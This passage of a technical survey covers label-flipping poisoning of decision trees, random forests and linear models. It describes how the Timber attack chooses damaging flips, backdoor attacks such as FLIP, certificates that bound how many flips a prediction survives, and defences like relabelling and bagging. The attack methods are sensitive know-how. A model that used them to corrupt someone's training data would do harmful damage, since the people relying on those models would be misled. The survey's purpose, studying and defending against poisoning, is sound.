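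Timber chooses the same flips as the full greedy search but regrows less of the tree for each trial. To split a node, the learning algorithm sorts the node's examples by every feature, so splitting the root, which holds all the data, takes the most computation. The root is also usually the node that a single flip is least likely to change. If a flip in the left branch doesn't change the root's split, the right branch stays unchanged too. If the flip does change the next split on the left, only the sub-tree below it has to be regrown. In an illustration by Calzavara and colleagues, that sub-tree holds 400 of the 1,000 training examples.

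### When one flip changes a split

Timber calls an example stable at a node if flipping its label would not change the node's best split. It can check this without regrowing any of the tree, because a split's gain depends only on how many examples of each class fall on either side. A single flip can therefore affect a split in at most four ways, depending on whether the example is positive or negative and whether it falls on the left or the right.

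Calzavara and colleagues give an example of a split with an entropy gain of 0.16. Their figures are consistent with a node of 11 examples, with four positives and one negative on the left and two positives and four negatives on the right. Flipping one label changes the gain to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44, depending on the example's side and original label. In large samples, symmetric noise shrinks all Gini gains by the same factor and so preserves their order, but an attacker can choose a flip that weakens one split and strengthens a competing split.

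Suppose these 11 examples are loans, positive means repaid, and the split separates high incomes from low ones. An alternative split on debt would put five repaid and two defaulted loans in the low-debt group, and one repaid and three defaulted loans in the high-debt group. The table shows how each possible label flip changes the gains of the two splits.

| Loan whose label flips | Number of such loans | Gain of income split | Gain of debt split | Best split changes? |
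|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | – |
| Repaid, high income, low debt | 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Repaid, high income, high debt | 1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Repaid, low income, low debt | 2 | 0.31 | 0.07 | No |
| Defaulted, high income, low debt | 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | No |
| Defaulted, low income, low debt | 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Defaulted, low income, high debt | 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | No |

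Five of the 11 label flips would make the tree split on debt instead of income. Each of the other six would leave this split unchanged but could change the tree further down.

Timber computes this information while it grows the tree. To test flipping an example's label, it follows the example from the root to the first node where the example is unstable, and regrows the tree from there. A faster version starts with the examples that require the least regrowing and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy.

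The upper splits were steadier on Musk2 (molecules classified as musks or non-musks) and Spambase (e-mails) than on Wine (chemical measurements of wines). With the faster version, for more than 60% of the examples in Musk2 and Spambase, flipping the label meant regrowing parts of the trees that held, on average, less than half of the training set. On Wine, this was true of fewer than 30% of the examples, so most single flips disturbed splits near the top of the trees, where a reader would look for the main rule.

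This difference affects the time saved. The table shows how long each search took to flip 10% of the labels, using 16 parallel threads.

| Data | Full greedy search | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
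| Breast Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

On Breast Cancer, which has only 569 examples, the extra bookkeeping made Timber slower than the plain search.

### Damage to small random forests

The four data sets have between 569 and 6,598 examples, and 80% of each was used for training. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and could flip 1% to 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. The attacks targeted forests of seven to 15 trees, with maximum depths of seven to 20 levels.

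Calzavara and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies the positive class. It equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that figure and the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The table shows the results at the 10% budget.

| Data | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, early stopping | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
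| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 96% | 88% |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 99% | 86% |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 94% | 81% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 96% | 71% |

The fall on Musk2 is the weakest evidence of how well Timber chooses its flips, though it looks the most dramatic. Only 15% of the molecules are positive, so a budget of 10% of all labels covers two-thirds of the positive ones. Even if the attacker flipped that many positives at random, most true positives would carry the wrong label, and a leaf containing only true positives would usually predict the wrong class. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips and left out the results because the flips did little damage, but they do not say whether they flipped only positive labels.

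The Breast Cancer results are better evidence that the attack selects labels skilfully. The published scores imply that the positive class is the larger one, so the budget covered only about 16% of that class's labels. Yet the attacked forest missed roughly 40% of the positive test cases. The exact figure is uncertain because the test set has only 114 cases.

Two older attacks that choose all their flips at once, without retraining, finished within seconds but did less damage. The better one lowered F1 to 0.49 on Musk2. Retraining during the search therefore seems to help more against forests than against the linear classifiers that Cinà and colleagues attacked with their density method.

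### How two defences performed

Calzavara and colleagues then tested two general-purpose defences against the poisoned data. Nearest-neighbour relabelling changes an example's label when enough of the most similar examples have a different one. Bagging trains separate forests on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, so each wrong label affects only some of the votes. The researchers tried many settings for each defence and kept the ones with the highest F1 on validation data, which favours the defender.

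| Data | Attack | F1, no defence | F1, relabelling | F1, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Timber | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Musk2 | Early stopping | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | Timber | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Wine | Early stopping | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | Timber | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | Early stopping | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | Timber | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
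| Breast Cancer | Early stopping | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Each defence recovered about 0.15 of F1 on average. F1 was still below that of the clean forest, by an average of 0.17 with relabelling and 0.16 with bagging.

The averages combine very different results across data sets. Bagging completely undid Timber's damage to F1 on Breast Cancer, but most of the damage remained on Musk2. When two-thirds of the positive labels are wrong, the neighbours of a mislabelled positive are often mislabelled too, and most subsets used in bagging contain a similar share of errors. Neither defence then has a reliable majority from which to correct the errors.

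The attacker also chose the flips to harm an undefended forest. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for flips that survive it, for example by mislabelling whole groups of similar examples, so these results may overstate the protection.

### What a greedy search can miss

Timber does not always find the most damaging flips. On Musk2, the early-stopping version did more damage than the full search, even though it examined fewer flips. A greedy search can also miss damage that requires several flips together, such as reversing the majority in the bank's leaf of five.

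Research on boosted trees suggests that this weakness may grow with the budget. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, looked for the training examples that most affected a given prediction. One method, which retrained the model without each example in turn, reliably found the single most influential example but chose poor groups. On average, removing its top two examples changed the prediction's loss less than removing only the top one.

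Re-ranking the remaining examples after every removal helped, but the method still performed worse than simpler ones that kept the tree structure fixed. Brophy and colleagues found that removing a single example could restructure the trees, and concluded that accounting for these changes misleads a greedy search. Timber also scores each flip by its exact effect on the regrown trees, so it may have the same problem, though this evidence comes from removing examples rather than flipping labels.

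Timber does not extend easily to boosted trees, because a flip that alters one tree can alter every later tree. Brophy and colleagues' BoostIn instead estimates how much a training example changes the value of each leaf it shares with a test example, and adds up the effects over all the trees. Calculating these influences for one test example took about a second or less on most data sets, while retraining without each training example in turn often took more than half an hour.

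They then randomised the labels that BoostIn ranked as most influential, which in a two-class problem means flipping them. Across 22 data sets and four implementations of boosted trees, this raised test loss more than randomising the labels chosen by any other method they compared. They describe this as a form of data poisoning, but they mostly report rankings and relative losses, so the damage is hard to compare with Timber's.

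### Changing one prediction with one record

An attacker who can write whole records and wants to change only one prediction may not need a search. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one randomly chosen training record with an exact copy of the target's record, but with the wrong label. The experiment covered 30 two-class data sets with 432 to 2,400 training records.

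That single copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (a boosted-tree model), and 1.8% for logistic regression. A copy with the correct label reversed none. The study was mainly about models that read a table without training on it, and Alparslan selected data sets on which those models did well, so the rates may differ on other data sets.

The usual way of building a forest explains its near-total failure. Each record has about a 63% chance of entering a tree's random resample. If the trees grow until every leaf contains only one class, every tree trained on the mislabeled copy puts the target in a leaf with the copy's wrong label. About 63 of 100 trees then vote for that label. A tree with at least 50 examples in every leaf could not isolate a single copy this way, but Alparslan did not test one.

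Exact copies are easy to find. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance industry, notes that deleting duplicate records could stop an attack that uses unmodified copies. An attacker could change the copies slightly, but they might then land in different leaves in some trees.

### From forests to a readable tree

Timber could attack a single tree with less computation than a forest, but its results do not show how much accuracy a readable tree would lose. On Breast Cancer, a tree with one split has an F1 score of 0.95 on clean data. Its two leaves would be large and nearly pure, and the 10% budget allows only about 45 flips among the 455 training examples, too few to outvote the correct labels in either leaf. The attacker could still make a different measurement the best split, which would change the rule a doctor reads even if accuracy stayed high.

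In the experiments, the attacker also has advantages that an insider at the bank might lack. The attacker knows every training record, and the victim retrains with the same settings after the attack. A bank that chose the tree's depth again using some trusted records might settle on a smaller tree with larger leaves, but Calzavara and colleagues did not test this.

No published attack appears to be designed specifically for rule lists or for trees whose splits are all optimised together. The plain greedy search works on any learner, so an attacker could already use it on both. Timber's shortcut should also work on greedily built rule lists, because a rule list is a one-sided tree, and flipping a label among the applicants who reach the third rule may leave the first two rules unchanged.

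This shortcut does not work for an optimal tree. The algorithm chooses all the splits together, so flipping one label deep in the tree can change which root split is best, and the attacker may have to rerun the whole search for each trial flip. This makes the attack slower to compute, but the tree is no harder to damage once the attacker has found the right labels to flip.

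## Proofs that a prediction survives a given amount of corruption

A certificate is a proof that no corruption up to a stated amount can change a given prediction. Researchers can certify decision trees and linear classifiers, but mostly against attackers who control about 1% of the training data or less. Most of the attacks described so far used 3% to 20%.

### Between the proof and the attack

A prediction's breaking point is the smallest number of changes to the training data that would alter the prediction. If an attacker gets a refused applicant approved by flipping 12 labels, the breaking point is at most 12. A certificate proving that no five or fewer flips can change the refusal puts it at six or more. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better proof can raise the lower one, but the exact breaking point is unknown until the two bounds are equal.

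For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified for the given corruption budget. No attack within that budget can push accuracy on the clean test set below this figure. Accuracy under attack may stay well above it, because the most harmful label flips differ between test examples and an attacker must choose one set of flips for all of them.

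A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a bank that approved every applicant would have perfectly stable predictions, including the wrong ones. If the bank's records are already corrupt, but by no more than the amount the certificate covers, then the clean records would have led to the same decision.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no attacker could change. Most methods are sound but incomplete, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe from attack.

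In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem and give it to a global solver. As in the work of Moreira Costa and colleagues, the solver returns both an attack and an upper bound on what any attack could achieve. The bound serves as a certificate, and it is exact if the attack reaches it.

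This takes a lot of computation even for linear models. On a synthetic data set with 100 training examples, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only for budgets of up to five label flips. For larger budgets it still gave a valid certificate, but with a gap between the certificate and the best attack. The proof also assumes that the initial weights and the order of the training examples are fixed.

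### Growing every possible tree at once

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, certify greedy trees against an attacker who may have added up to $n$ records to the training set. Because nobody knows which records are false, the clean training set could be the current one with any $n$ or fewer records removed. As with label flips, there are too many possible training sets to grow a tree for each.

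Their tool, Antidote, works with ranges instead. A greedy algorithm uses only the number of examples of each class on either side of a split, and it is easy to bound how much $n$ removals can change those counts. Antidote also follows only the path that one applicant takes through the tree, since the other branches cannot affect that applicant's prediction.

Suppose the bank grows a tree with a single split and can choose between missed payments and income. Its 100 loans divide as follows:

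| Split | Group | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Two or more | 5 | 25 |
| Missed payments | Fewer than two | 65 | 5 |
| Income | Low | 28 | 22 |
| Income | High | 42 | 8 |

To score a split, the algorithm multiplies each group's size by its Gini impurity and adds the two results. It picks the split with the lowest score. On the recorded data, splitting on missed payments scores 17.6 and splitting on income scores 38.1. If up to two loans may be false, interval arithmetic bounds the first score between 10.5 and 19.4 and the second between 31.7 and 41.3. These ranges do not overlap, so the algorithm splits on missed payments for every possible training set.

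For an applicant with no missed payments, the share of repaid loans in the applicant's group is lowest, at 63/68, if both false records are repayments, and highest, at 65/68, if both are defaults. The share is always above one half, so the bank would approve the applicant whichever records were false, and the prediction has a certificate for two added loans.

With five false loans, the two splits' score ranges begin to overlap, so Antidote has to consider both splits. An applicant with no missed payments but a low income could then fall into either of two groups. In the low-income group, the repaid share could be as low as 23/45, which is just enough to certify approval. With six false loans, it could be 22/44, which is a tie, so the proof fails.

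The prediction is still safe with six false loans. Removing a loan lowers a split's score by less than 2 and never raises it, so missed payments would score at most 17.6 and still beat income, which would score more than 26 (lower is better). The method is sound but can't prove this prediction safe, because its intervals allow all six false loans to be in every group at once.

For deeper trees, Antidote repeats the process in each group that the applicant might reach. Drews and colleagues tested it on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Trees two levels deep classified 97.6% of test images correctly. For these trees, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would survive 64 added images, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof took about 13 minutes on average and covered more than $10^{174}$ possible training sets.

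Antidote can either merge the possible training sets after each split, which is fast but loosens the ranges, or track them separately. On black-and-white versions of the images, with trees three levels deep and the same budget, merging certified 15 predictions in under a second each, while tracking the sets separately certified 52 in an average of 32 seconds.

### Certificates for flipped and missing labels

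Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the method to wrong labels and missing records. If a group of $N$ examples contains $c$ from one class, the share of that class after up to $l$ label flips lies in the range

$$\left[\frac{c-\min(l,c)}{N},\; \frac{c+\min(l,N-c)}{N}\right]$$

If up to $m$ records are missing from the group, the range is

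$$\left[\frac{c}{N+m},\; \frac{c+m}{N+m}\right]$$

By the first formula, the prediction in the bank's leaf of five defaulters survives two flips if the splits above it hold. By the second, it survives four missing records, since five defaulters out of nine would still be a majority, but five missing records could produce a tie. A flip does more harm than a missing record because it takes a vote from one class and gives it to the other.

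The second formula covers infinitely many training sets, because the missing borrowers could have had any income or debt. A computer therefore could not try every set.

Meyer and colleagues tested one-split trees on the COMPAS court records and a survey of drug use, and two-level trees on the Adult census data. The table shows the percentage of test predictions they could certify when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

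| Data | Training records | 0.05% flipped | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |

The two blank entries are tests that ran out of memory. The percentages count every prediction with a certificate, including wrong ones. The COMPAS tree was only 64% accurate, so when 81.9% of its predictions had certificates, at least 18% of its predictions were both wrong and provably stable.

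Meyer and colleagues attribute the low COMPAS figures to how poorly the best split separates the classes. When a split leaves the classes mixed, a few flipped labels can reverse a group's majority or make another split the best one. With 0.4% of labels open to flipping, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for White women and 38.8% for White men, but none for Black defendants, because the split separated their records less cleanly.

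Loose intervals alone could have produced such a difference. To check, the researchers changed records at random and regrew the tree, and more predictions actually changed among Black defendants than among White ones. This supports their conclusion that the disparity comes from the data. Many other predictions had neither a certificate nor a known set of changes that would reverse them.

More predictions can be certified if it is known where errors are likely. When the COMPAS errors were assumed to affect only Black defendants recorded as reoffending, the share of predictions with certificates at the 1% budget rose from 3.0% to 24.2%. These certificates are guaranteed to hold only if that assumption is correct.

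### Averaging over random flips

The tree methods certify an existing learning algorithm. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) instead change the classifier to make it easier to certify. In principle, they train a model on every possible pattern of flipped training labels, weight each model's prediction by the probability of its pattern when each label is flipped at random with probability $q$, and return the prediction with the most total weight.

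An attacker who changes $r$ labels before this process starts only shifts the probabilities of the patterns. The size of the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the winning answer has a share $p$ of the vote, it is certain to stay the winner as long as

$$r \;\leq\; \frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Certification requires a very large majority. With $q = 0.1$, a 99.9% vote certifies a prediction against only one label flip. Certifying it against ten would require the losing answer to receive less than about one part in seven quadrillion of the vote, which no feasible number of sampled models could establish.

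Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least-squares classifiers, in which the training labels affect the score in a simple way. If the labels are 0 or 1, the score of a new applicant is

$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

and the model predicts class 1 when $s$ is at least one half. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the features of the training examples and the applicant, but not on any label. Under random flips, $s$ is therefore a sum of independent terms, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the chance that it falls on the wrong side:

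$$P\left(s \leq \tfrac12\right) \;\leq\; \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\alpha_i y_i}\right]$$

The bound gives a safe value for $p$ without training any extra models, so the certificate has no sampling error. A tighter but slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips.

On Dogfish, with 1,800 training photographs, the attacker could choose new label flips for each test image. With 23 flips or fewer per image, the attacker changed more than 99% of an undefended logistic regression's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips, about 1.3% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels.

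The Dogfish comparison changes both the loss and the smoothing, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from smoothing. The protection also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On the digits 1 and 7, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, against 99.1% for the undefended one.

Choosing $q$ involves a trade-off. More random noise makes the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from chance, but it also shrinks the majority. The best results on Dogfish came from flipping one label in 10,000. The final classifier is harder to interpret than an ordinary linear model because its decision is a vote over many sets of weights.

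### How many labels separate a refusal from an approval

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few labels someone could change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives a particular applicant the desired answer. This question doesn't depend on the loss function or training method, which a bank may not want to reveal and an attacker may not know.

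This number, $r$, is the smallest number of original labels that a linear classifier can disagree with while giving the desired answer. Gupta and colleagues prove that finding $r$ is NP-hard by reducing vertex cover to it, the same problem that Angluin and Laird used in their hardness proof for conjunctions. Their tool, RobustRange, therefore computes lower and upper bounds on $r$.

RobustRange finds a lower limit on $r$ by dividing the training set into small parts, solving the problem exactly in each and adding up the answers. The total cannot exceed $r$, because $r$ requires a single classifier for all the parts, while the separate solutions can each use a different one. It finds an upper limit by adding many copies of the applicant with the desired label, training a linear classifier and counting the original labels that differ from its predictions.

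The two limits are usually far apart. The table gives averages over the test examples.

| Data | Training examples | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

Changing two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier mistake one handwritten 0 for a 4. On the census data, the lower limit was above 500 for 5% of the test examples but zero for most of the others.

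The lower limit does not certify the model that the bank trains, because a real model does not have to fit every altered label. In the earlier example with four loans, the model has no intercept, so only one other rule is possible, and it disagrees with all four labels. By this definition $r$ is 4, but flipping the labels of loan A and any one other loan reversed every prediction.

A valid guarantee does follow for empirical risk minimisation. Suppose some classifier that gives the original answer makes $e$ errors on the clean labels. After $k$ flips it makes at most $e+k$ errors, while any classifier that gives the attacker's answer makes at least $r-k$. The attacker can succeed only if the second number is no larger than the first, so

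$$k \;\geq\; \frac{r-e}{2}$$

For the four loans, $e$ is zero and the formula gives two flips, which is exactly right. On noisy data, $e$ can easily exceed the lower limit for $r$, in which case the formula gives no guarantee.

The upper limit does not guarantee a successful attack either. Gupta and colleagues changed the labels identified in computing it and retrained linear models. The retrained models gave the target the desired answer in 93% of cases on the loan data, 33% on the census data and 17% on the digits. The attack can fail because other linear classifiers can fit the same altered labels without giving that answer.

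### Counting the votes of separate models

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a way to certify almost any kind of classifier by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one model on each and taking a majority vote. Each label belongs to exactly one part, so flipping one label can change at most one vote. The division must not depend on the labels, or one flip could move examples between parts and affect several models.

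Suppose the bank trains 100 models, 62 approve an applicant and 38 refuse, and a tie means approval. Each vote changed from approval to refusal narrows the gap of 24 by two. Changing 12 votes produces a tie, so the attacker must change 13 to get a refusal, and the approval is certified against 12 flips.

This calculation assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, instead use the number of flips each model requires. If each of the bank's approving models takes at least three flips to change, the attacker needs at least $13 \times 3 = 39$ flips, so the certificate covers 38.

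With more than two classes, an attacker can also weaken the leading class by moving some of its votes to a third class. Finding the combination of changes that needs the least corruption is a version of the knapsack problem, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues show how to solve it in polynomial time.

Using this information changes the best number of parts. Training hundreds of models is usually meant to produce a larger lead in votes, but it also leaves each model with less data, so fewer flips can change it. The table shows the median number of flips that Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify for correctly classified test images, using base models with a strong penalty on large weights.

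| Data | Few parts | Flips certified | Many parts | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

With a weak penalty, the pattern reversed and more parts gave stronger guarantees, because each model was easy to change even when it had plenty of data. Using few parts therefore helps only when the base models are already robust.

A single model trained on all the data often did even better. On the digits 1 and 7, one such model kept a certified accuracy close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. If one robust model can have the stronger certificate, a bank does not have to give up a readable model to get a guarantee.

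### Does a readable structure make exact proofs easier?

For one kind of linear model, an exact certificate requires little more than sorting a list. When the labels are +1 or −1, the score of a ridge regression is also a weighted sum of the training labels. Let $a_i$ be the amount that label $i$ contributes in favour of the present prediction, and $S$ the total of these amounts. Flipping label $i$ lowers the total by $2a_i$, so a set of flips reverses the prediction when

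$$\sum_{i\,\text{flipped}} a_i > \frac{S}{2}$$

The contributions do not depend on each other, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that, for two classes, this greedy procedure gives the exact minimum number of flips that changes the prediction.

In the four-loan example, A, B, C and D contribute in the proportions 3, 1, 1 and 2, which total 7. Loan A alone falls short of half the total, 3.5, but A and D together reach 5. The breaking point is therefore two flips, which matches the result of checking all ten possible attacks.

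The proof is easy because the score is linear in the labels, and that linearity has little to do with whether a person can interpret the model. The same procedure works for a ridge regression with ten interpretable weights and for one with thousands of features taken from a neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly applied it to infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to this kind of regression.

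Some steps that make a linear model readable can invalidate the proof. If the bank uses the labels to select a few features, as the lasso does, a flipped label can change which features enter the model, so the contributions are no longer fixed. Retuning the penalty on the corrupted records causes the same problem. The certificate is valid if the bank chooses the features and the penalty without using these labels.

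Linear SVMs usually lack this property as well. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain it by penalising large weights so strongly that every training example has the same influence, whatever its label. This can reduce accuracy, although the models stayed competitive on CIFAR-10.

Greedy trees benefit from their structure in a different way. A proof has to follow only one applicant's path, and a short path has few splits, so shallow trees are easier to certify as well as to read. With 64 possible false images, Antidote's more precise version took an average of 0.3 seconds for trees with one level, 32 seconds for three levels and 933 seconds for four. Yes-or-no features also make trees easier to read and certify. In greyscale images, by contrast, every brightness value is a possible threshold, and the same version finished none of the proofs within an hour with three levels and a budget of 0.05%.

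The certificates for trees are not exact. Antidote also follows the greedy algorithm step by step, so it does not cover trees whose splits are all optimised together. The same ranges should work for greedily built rule lists, but none of these studies tested one. The studies also did not certify a concept bottleneck model, where an attacker could corrupt the concept labels as well as the final answers.

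### Certified budgets and the budgets of attacks

The table compares some of the strongest results with the share of training data that the attacker controls.

| Model and data | Attacker's budget | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level tree, digits 1 and 7 | 64 added images (0.5%) | 38% of predictions unchanged |
| One-split tree, COMPAS | 9 flips (0.2%) | 48% of predictions unchanged |
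| Two-level tree, Adult | 130 flips (0.4%) | 35% of predictions unchanged |
| Smoothed linear model, Dogfish | 23 flips (1.3%) | 81% of predictions correct and unchanged |
| Ten-model vote, CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (0.4%) | Half of the correct predictions unchanged |

Calzavara and colleagues' attack on small forests flipped up to 10% of the labels, and Xiao and colleagues needed to flip about 20% to bring SVMs close to random guessing. Even Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with random flips started at 5%. The smoothed Dogfish classifier is an exception among the certified models, since its certified accuracy stayed above 50% until the budget exceeded 5%. For the trees, most predictions have neither a certificate nor a known attack over a wide range of budgets.

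Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. On Dogfish, the attacker who changed nearly every prediction of an undefended model could choose a new set of up to 23 flips for each test image. Suya and colleagues' strongest attack had to use the same corrupted data for all test images, and raised a linear SVM's error by only about eight points at a 3% budget. A certificate for each prediction protects against an attacker who can target each test image separately, so it has to cover far more than a certificate for average accuracy.

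Nobody has shown that tree certificates hold for a bank with a million loans. The largest tree experiment here used 32,561 records and ran out of memory when the budget for label flips reached 0.7%.

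## Defences tested against corrupted labels

Defenders can clean the labels before training, change how the model learns, or train many models and combine their predictions by vote. All three approaches have recovered lost accuracy in experiments, sometimes nearly all of it. But most attackers in these experiments did not know about the defence, and few of the defended models were simple enough for a person to read.

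### Relabelling an example by its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour relabelling, one of the two defences tried against Timber, assumes that similar examples should have the same label. In the version by Paudice and colleagues, each training example takes the most common label among the $k$ other examples most similar to it if that label's share reaches a threshold.

Suppose a bank employee changes one outcome from "repaid" to "defaulted" for a borrower with low debts and no missed payments. With $k = 10$, the method looks up the ten most similar borrowers. If nine of them are labelled "repaid", their 90% share exceeds a threshold of one half, so the method changes the label back. Scattered errors are easy to correct this way. If chance flips 20% of the labels in a region where everyone repaid, the probability that more than half of a borrower's ten neighbours have wrong labels is only about 0.6%.

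Small groups and borderline cases are harder for the method. Each of the bank's five heavily indebted defaulters has only four neighbours from the same group. If the other six neighbours have slightly smaller debts and repaid, 60% of the neighbours are labelled "repaid". Even without an attack, the method then changes all five correct default labels to "repaid", and a tree trained on the result learns the less accurate lenient rule.

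Setting $k = 4$ would protect the group on clean data, but not against an attacker who flips three of the five labels. The two defaulters still labelled correctly would then each have three neighbours labelled "repaid" and one labelled "defaulted", so the method would relabel them "repaid" as well.

Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change correct labels where the classes overlap. They expect it to make about as many of these mistakes in each class, with little effect on the classifier. This expectation is reasonable along a long boundary between two large classes, but not for a small group of examples surrounded by the other class.

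Relabelling was tested on linear classifiers with 100 training examples, against the greedy attack that had multiplied the error by 2.8 to 6 when it flipped 20 labels. With relabelling, the error after 20 flips was similar to the error on clean data for breast cancer and spam, and slightly higher for handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly.

The attacker chose these flips to harm an undefended classifier. The defender also had 100 trusted examples for choosing $k$, as many as there were in the training set. A classifier trained only on the trusted examples would probably have matched one trained on clean labels, so the test does not show that relabelling is better than discarding the suspect data.

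The best settings also depend on how many labels are wrong, which a defender rarely knows. A larger $k$ worked better when the attacker flipped many labels, and a smaller one when the attacker flipped few or none. Lower thresholds gave more protection but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

### Measuring similarity without the suspect labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows that a neighbour check can fail if it compares examples using features learned from the corrupted labels. The paper studies FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the labels. With 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 changed, a neural network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Its accuracy on clean test images fell by only about three percentage points.

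The researchers scored each label by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that disagreed with it. They measured this check by its AUC, the chance that a flipped label scores higher than a correct one. For an attack that mislabelled dogs as cats, the AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, when they found neighbours using the attacked network's features. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. As a control, they trained the same network on correct labels, and its features gave 0.995. Training on the false labels therefore caused the failure, presumably by moving the features of the mislabelled dogs close to those of the cats.

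A bank could apply the same principle by comparing borrowers on recorded income and debts, which do not depend on the outcome labels. However, Dey and Islam did not test tabular data, and DINOv2 may have worked well partly because its training images resembled those in CIFAR-10.

They also removed the most suspicious images and retrained the network. The table compares the neighbour check with two other audits. One checks whether an image is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. The other, an earlier defence called SPECTRE, looks for unusual groups in the attacked network's features.

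| Attack | Audit | Images removed, of 50,000 | Clean test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Neighbours | 2,981 | 92.0% | 8.6% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
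| Dog to cat | Neighbours | 2,728 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit on the dog-to-cat attack (0.959 against 0.951). But after the defender used it to remove the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time. The AUC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, while the defender removes only the few thousand at the top.

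Dey and Islam then let the attacker see the class-average score and flip only labels that would look normal. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the audit found 1.4% of these flips. But avoiding detection also weakened the attack. After the audit removed 5% of the images, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time, about as often as when the attacker ignored the audit. This attacker could choose which labels to change but not the new labels, so one who could choose both might do better.

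### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Attackers gained much more from knowing the defence in experiments with linear SVMs. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added the defender's filters to the bilevel problem as constraints, so every poisoned example had to pass them.
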